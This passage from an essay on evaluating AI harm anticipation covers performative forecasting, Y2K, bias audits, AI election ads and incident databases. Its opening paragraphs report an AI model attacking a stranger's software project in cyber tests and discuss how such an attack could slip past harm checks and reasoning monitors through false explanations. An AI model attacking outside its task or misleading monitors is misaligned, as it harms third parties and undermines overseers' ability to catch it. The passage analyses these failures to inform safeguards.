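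A developer could try to close the gap by asking a second copy of the model, before any risky action, whether the action is harmful, and blocking it if the answer is yes. The replays suggest this would work only when the evidence is already strong. Given the original summary, Mythos 5 usually did not say the attack was harmful and out of bounds, so the check would probably have let it through. Software that monitors the model's reasoning has a similar problem, because a false explanation can make an attack look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident involving Mythos 5, in which such an explanation would probably have kept one of the company's monitors from flagging the model's behavior.

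An explicit prohibition worked better than information about the victim. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 other additions, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This supports putting firm limits in an agent's agenda instead of relying on the agent to infer them from the harm it might do. But with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. At the observed rate of 12 percent, the chance of at least one attack in ten such situations is about 72 percent (1 − 0.88¹⁰). All these runs began when the model was about to attack, so these figures don't apply to ordinary use.

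The limits therefore also need protection that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. AISI's cyber tests no longer include internet access by default. Without a connection, an agent can't submit code to a stranger's project, even if it has concluded that the stranger isn't real.

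## Judging whether anticipation worked

When people foresee a harm and prevent it, the result looks the same as a false alarm, because the harm doesn't occur in either case. For example, AISI now runs its cyber tests offline by default. If a year passes without another attack on a stranger's project, it will be hard to tell whether the precaution prevented any attacks or there would have been none anyway.

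The best-known example in computing is the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared the programs would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on January 1. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted the money.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

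The American sociologist Robert Merton described two ways in which a belief about the future can change it. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, people's reaction to the belief makes it true, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. In a self-defeating prophecy, which Merton called "suicidal" in 1936, their reaction makes it false. People who warn about AI usually hope their predictions will be self-defeating.

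Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the same worry in 1928. Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing a forecast could make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can account for people's reactions to it and still be correct.

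*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. If a bank's software rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. A prediction of crime can instead make the crime less likely, because the police may respond by patrolling the area.

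Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* that scammers will use cloned voices to rob many of a bank's customers this year. The more alarming the announcement, the more precautions people take, so the true probability becomes

*q* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

The last column of the table gives the forecaster's average Brier score, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better.

| Announced probability | True probability after the announcement | Average score |
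|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If nobody hears a warning, the probability is 0.6. Announcing 0.6 lowers it to 0.3, so the forecast looks twice as high as it should have been. Only a forecast of 0.4 is still correct once announced. Announcing certainty leads to the best result in the table for the customers, but it also earns the forecaster the worst score.

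Perdomo and colleagues would call 0.4 "performatively stable", because the evidence that follows the announcement gives no reason to change it. The forecast with the best average score is slightly higher here, at 0.425, which scores 0.239, because a stronger warning makes the harm a little rarer and so a little easier to forecast.

A forecaster who could measure the true probability each year might reach 0.4 by announcing the previous year's measurement. Announcing 0.6 produces 0.3, announcing 0.3 produces 0.45, announcing 0.45 produces 0.375, and the forecasts approach 0.4. This works only if people don't react too strongly. If each percentage point added to the forecast lowered the risk by a full point, announcing 0.6 would cut the risk to zero, announcing zero would bring it back to 0.6, and the forecasts would never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result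 for software that its owners keep retraining on new data.

A forecast can be accurate and still do harm. Perdomo shows that forecasters can always efficiently find self-consistent predictions, which remain accurate after people react to them, but that these predictions are often undesirable. Suppose announcing a 50 percent chance of a bank run frightens enough depositors to make the chance 50 percent, while announcing a zero percent chance keeps depositors calm, so the chance stays at zero. Both forecasts are accurate, but the first creates the risk of a run. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether the aim is to match the outcome or to improve it.

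In the cloned-voice example, a forecaster who cared only about the customers might announce 100 percent every time. But nine times in ten the harm would not occur, and people would start to discount the warnings. Suppose that after two such warnings, announcing 100 percent lowers the risk by only 10 points instead of 50. Over twenty similar threats, the forecaster who exaggerates can expect 2 × 0.1 + 18 × 0.5 = 9.2 harms, while one who announces 40 percent each time and keeps people's trust can expect 8. The forecaster who exaggerates also has no stronger warning left for a threat that is certain.

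A more honest approach is to give two probabilities, such as 60 percent if nobody acts and 10 percent if the bank takes every precaution. The gap between them is the reason to act, and neither number changes when people hear it. But only one of the two situations will happen, so nobody can score the other probability directly.

### Outcome, comparison and process

The simplest way to judge anticipation is to see whether the harm occurred. If it did, the precautions were insufficient, although the harm might have been worse without them. If it didn't, the result means little when the precaution was a good one. Suppose there was an even chance that a danger was real, meaning that it would have caused harm if nobody had acted, and that the precaution stops a real danger 80 percent of the time. After a year without harm, the chance that the danger was real is still

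(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

If nobody had taken the precaution, the same quiet year would have shown that there was no danger.

Another way to judge a precaution is to compare places or periods with and without it. Suppose monthly scams fall from 10 to 6 in districts with a new rule, and from 10 to 8 in similar districts without it. The rule probably prevented 2 scams a month rather than 4. Italy and Russia prepared much less for the year 2000 problem than the United States did and also reported few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But these countries also used software that foreign companies had already repaired, so they benefited from precautions taken elsewhere. The same difficulty arises with AI, because a developer that fixes a model to satisfy one regulator will often ship the same fix everywhere.

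Researchers can test a precaution in software by running the system again without it. The replays of Mythos 5's attack, with and without an explicit prohibition, are much better evidence of whether a precaution worked than a year without incidents. However, they cover only what the model does, and researchers can't rerun a labor market or an election to see what would have happened without the precaution.

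The third way is to judge the process, as Katzman and colleagues propose for liability. Evaluators would also look at what a team had ready for harms it failed to prevent and, in the veterans' example, whether marginalized users trusted the response and had any influence on later updates. Evaluators can judge a process before anything goes wrong, even when the catastrophe could happen only once. But a good process can protect people against something that was never likely, much as the agent in the grid could earn a high score for buying a grappling hook it didn't need.

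| Way of judging | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | That the precautions were not enough | Whether a quiet period was due to prevention, luck or a false alarm |
| Comparison | Roughly how much harm a precaution prevented | Much about unique events, or about precautions that reach everyone |
| Process | Whether people looked carefully and acted on what they found | Whether this reduced harm |

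The methods can also give conflicting results. A team might follow every step and still suffer a disaster, or skip them all and avoid one by luck, so an evaluator who uses only one method will sometimes reward the wrong people.

### Biased algorithms

Lazar credits early research with limiting the harm from biased algorithms, but slow adoption could also explain why the harm was smaller than people feared. Audits of face-analysis software offer a way to separate these two explanations. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified a person's gender from a photograph. The software misclassified darker-skinned women 21 to 35 percent of the time and lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time.

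Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

This supports Lazar, because slow adoption can't explain why the companies that researchers had publicly criticized did better than the other two. But the evidence is limited, because without earlier figures for Kairos and Amazon, nobody can tell whether they were improving too. The test also measured errors on photographs of members of parliament, not who lost a job or was wrongly arrested. All of the software was already on sale, so the audits were closer to a quick reaction than to foresight. Lazar allows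 for this by saying that researchers intervened beforehand "or at least early".

His premise that the harm was fairly modest is also uncertain, because people can suffer discrimination without knowing it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated patients' needs from past spending on their care, which was lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The patients had no way to notice the harm, and researchers discovered it only because they obtained the records.

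Counting incidents doesn't show whether anticipation worked either. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that discrimination and toxic content account for 27 percent, or about 235, of 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. That count would be the same whether early research had halved the number from about 470 or had no effect.

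The audits suggest that researchers probably got particular companies to fix particular errors. Supporting Lazar's larger claim, that such work is the reason discrimination has been reined in, would require comparing systems that researchers examined early with equally common ones that they ignored.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that people expected the election to be the "first AI election". In December 2024, the fact-checking organization PolitiFact concluded that it had not been. Many viral fakes were real recordings edited deceptively without AI. Politicians also dismissed real material as fake, as when Donald Trump falsely claimed that a crowd of Kamala Harris's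 supporters was AI-generated.

Lazar, too, treats the warnings about democracy as a failure and the warnings about bias as a success, although the harm was smaller than people feared in both cases and he has no case without warnings to compare with either. He is judging the reasoning behind the warnings. Researchers who worried about bias explained how it would arise and what would reduce it, while some people who worried about democracy reasoned from the technology alone. This fairly distinguishes good warnings from bad ones, but it doesn't establish what either prevented.

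Precautions may explain some of the calm in 2024. That February, twenty technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in elections. OpenAI later reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the vote. But anyone ChatGPT refused could use another tool or edit a real video, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how much deception they prevented.

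Two years later, campaigns used AI on a much larger scale. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Spending on such ads in the whole 2024 campaign was less than $50,000. By October 11, the group had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose its use.

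Disclosure seems to have become less common during the year. In May, 16 of the 33 AI ads (48 percent) in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* carried a disclaimer. If fewer than 66 of the 220 did in October, then fewer than 50 of the 187 ads found since May did, or under about 27 percent. Part of this fall could be due to the researchers getting better at spotting unlabeled ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers follow news reports, search for disclaimers and watch for AI visuals. Subtle, unlabeled uses are the hardest to find this way, so the true share without disclosure and the true spending are probably higher.

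These figures measure use, and the ads' effect on voters is much harder to determine. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported that after a bad election night for their party, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. An ad for his opponent, Ken Paxton, had shown a fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon.

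Talarico's victory doesn't show that the ads had no effect, because they could have reduced his margin, say from six points to four. Comparing all the candidates who used AI ads with those who didn't wouldn't help much, because most who used them were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans.

The ads could also do damage that has little to do with who wins. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that candidates may spend their time correcting falsehoods instead of explaining their policies, and that an ad can influence voters even when they recognize it as AI. He said other voters may decide "I'm not going to believe anything". These are possibilities, and the spending figures don't measure any of them.

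Researchers could run an experiment in which they show some voters an AI ad, others the same ad with a label, and others a conventional ad with the same message, then ask all of them about the candidates a few weeks later. Including the conventional ad would help researchers isolate what AI adds, since attack ads existed long before AI.

State laws offer another comparison. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that 28 states have passed laws on AI in political ads, most of which require disclosure, and PolitiFact notes that Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election. Researchers could check whether disclosure was more common in states that required it, or whether deepfakes became rarer in Texas during those 30 days. The results would be rough, because online ads cross state borders and campaigns change their advertising near an election anyway. They would also be better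 evidence of whether the laws changed the ads than of whether the ads changed votes.

On present evidence, the people who warned of widespread AI use in campaigns were right that it was coming but expected it too soon. Ridout says campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about ethics and about how their supporters will react. This explains the near absence of paid AI ads in 2024 better than safeguards do, since American law was still weak in 2026, when campaigns used AI heavily. The 2024 warnings also covered foreign operations and anonymous fakes, which ad spending doesn't measure. There is still no proof that AI ads have changed many votes. But an election official who stopped preparing because 2024 seemed like a false alarm would have been badly placed in 2026.

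### Foreseen harms and recorded incidents

Researchers can compare many foreseen harms at once with the harms that later occur. Rao and colleagues collected about 461,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Only 14 percent of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the website's blank template. The researchers compared the risks that developers mentioned with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, and with the harms in the AI Incident Database.

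| Kind of harm | Share of developers' warnings | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other warnings were about bias and toxic content (44 percent, compared with 27 percent of incidents) or technical failures (37 percent, compared with 24). Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook harms that depend on how people choose to use AI. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 percent of the incidents. Similarly, when other researchers asked people to list harms at the design stage, many began with ways the software could fail.

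The blind spot is probably real, but the comparison can't prove it. If developers foresee a harm and prevent it, it will appear often in their warnings and seldom among the incidents. The gap between 44 and 27 percent could therefore mean that developers worry too much about bias, or that their concern led them to prevent some of it. Some developers may also have been describing harms they had already read about, since the model cards are from July 2024 and many of the incidents are older.

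*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) deals better with the dates. It matches 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had in force on the day of each incident, and with each company's next filing, so it can distinguish risks that a company had already disclosed from those it added afterward. Disclosure is still a weak sign of anticipation, because a company can warn its investors about a danger without doing anything to protect its users.

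Vague warnings also make foresight look better than it is. Rao and colleagues found developers warning that a model "makes mistakes", which will match almost any incident. Broad categories have the same effect. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), a study of harms from the use of personal data, fitted 35 of 36 incidents in schools and workplaces into at least one of 14 categories. But the nine incidents in the "ethics" category included surveillance of children, deepfakes and unfair tools for managing workers. A school that had foreseen "an ethical problem" would not have known which of these to prepare for.

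### What incident databases leave out

All of these comparisons depend on the incident records, which have gaps of their own. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and AIAAIC as three commonly used collections. Each defines an incident differently, and all suffer from reporting bias. AIAAIC's definition requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public". If managers at the VA gradually cut counseling because a chatbot was popular, the cuts would not meet this definition, because they would not be sudden and might not become public.

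Reporting bias can reverse which harm looks more common. Suppose AI causes 1,000 frauds and 3,000 cases of people losing skills they need at work. If journalists report 10 percent of the frauds and 1 percent of the lost skills, a database will contain 100 frauds and 30 cases of lost skills. Rao and colleagues make a similar point in defense of the researchers they studied, whose concern about slow social harms they consider forward-looking. They may be right, but anyone whose fears never appear in the data can say that the data are incomplete. Measuring these harms therefore requires sources that don't rely on the news, such as surveys or employment records.

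The AI Incident Database records some harms that nearly happened. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that an incident can be an "alleged harm or near harm event", such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The editors keep a separate category of "issues" for harms that have yet to occur or be detected, and plan to align it with what the OECD calls hazards. Near misses help in judging anticipation because they show that a danger was real even though nobody got hurt.

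When an engineer removes a dangerous feature during design, there is no near miss to record. The only evidence is the earlier version and the tests that exposed the problem, which are inside the company. A developer that kept both could later show an outside evaluator what the product would have done without the change.
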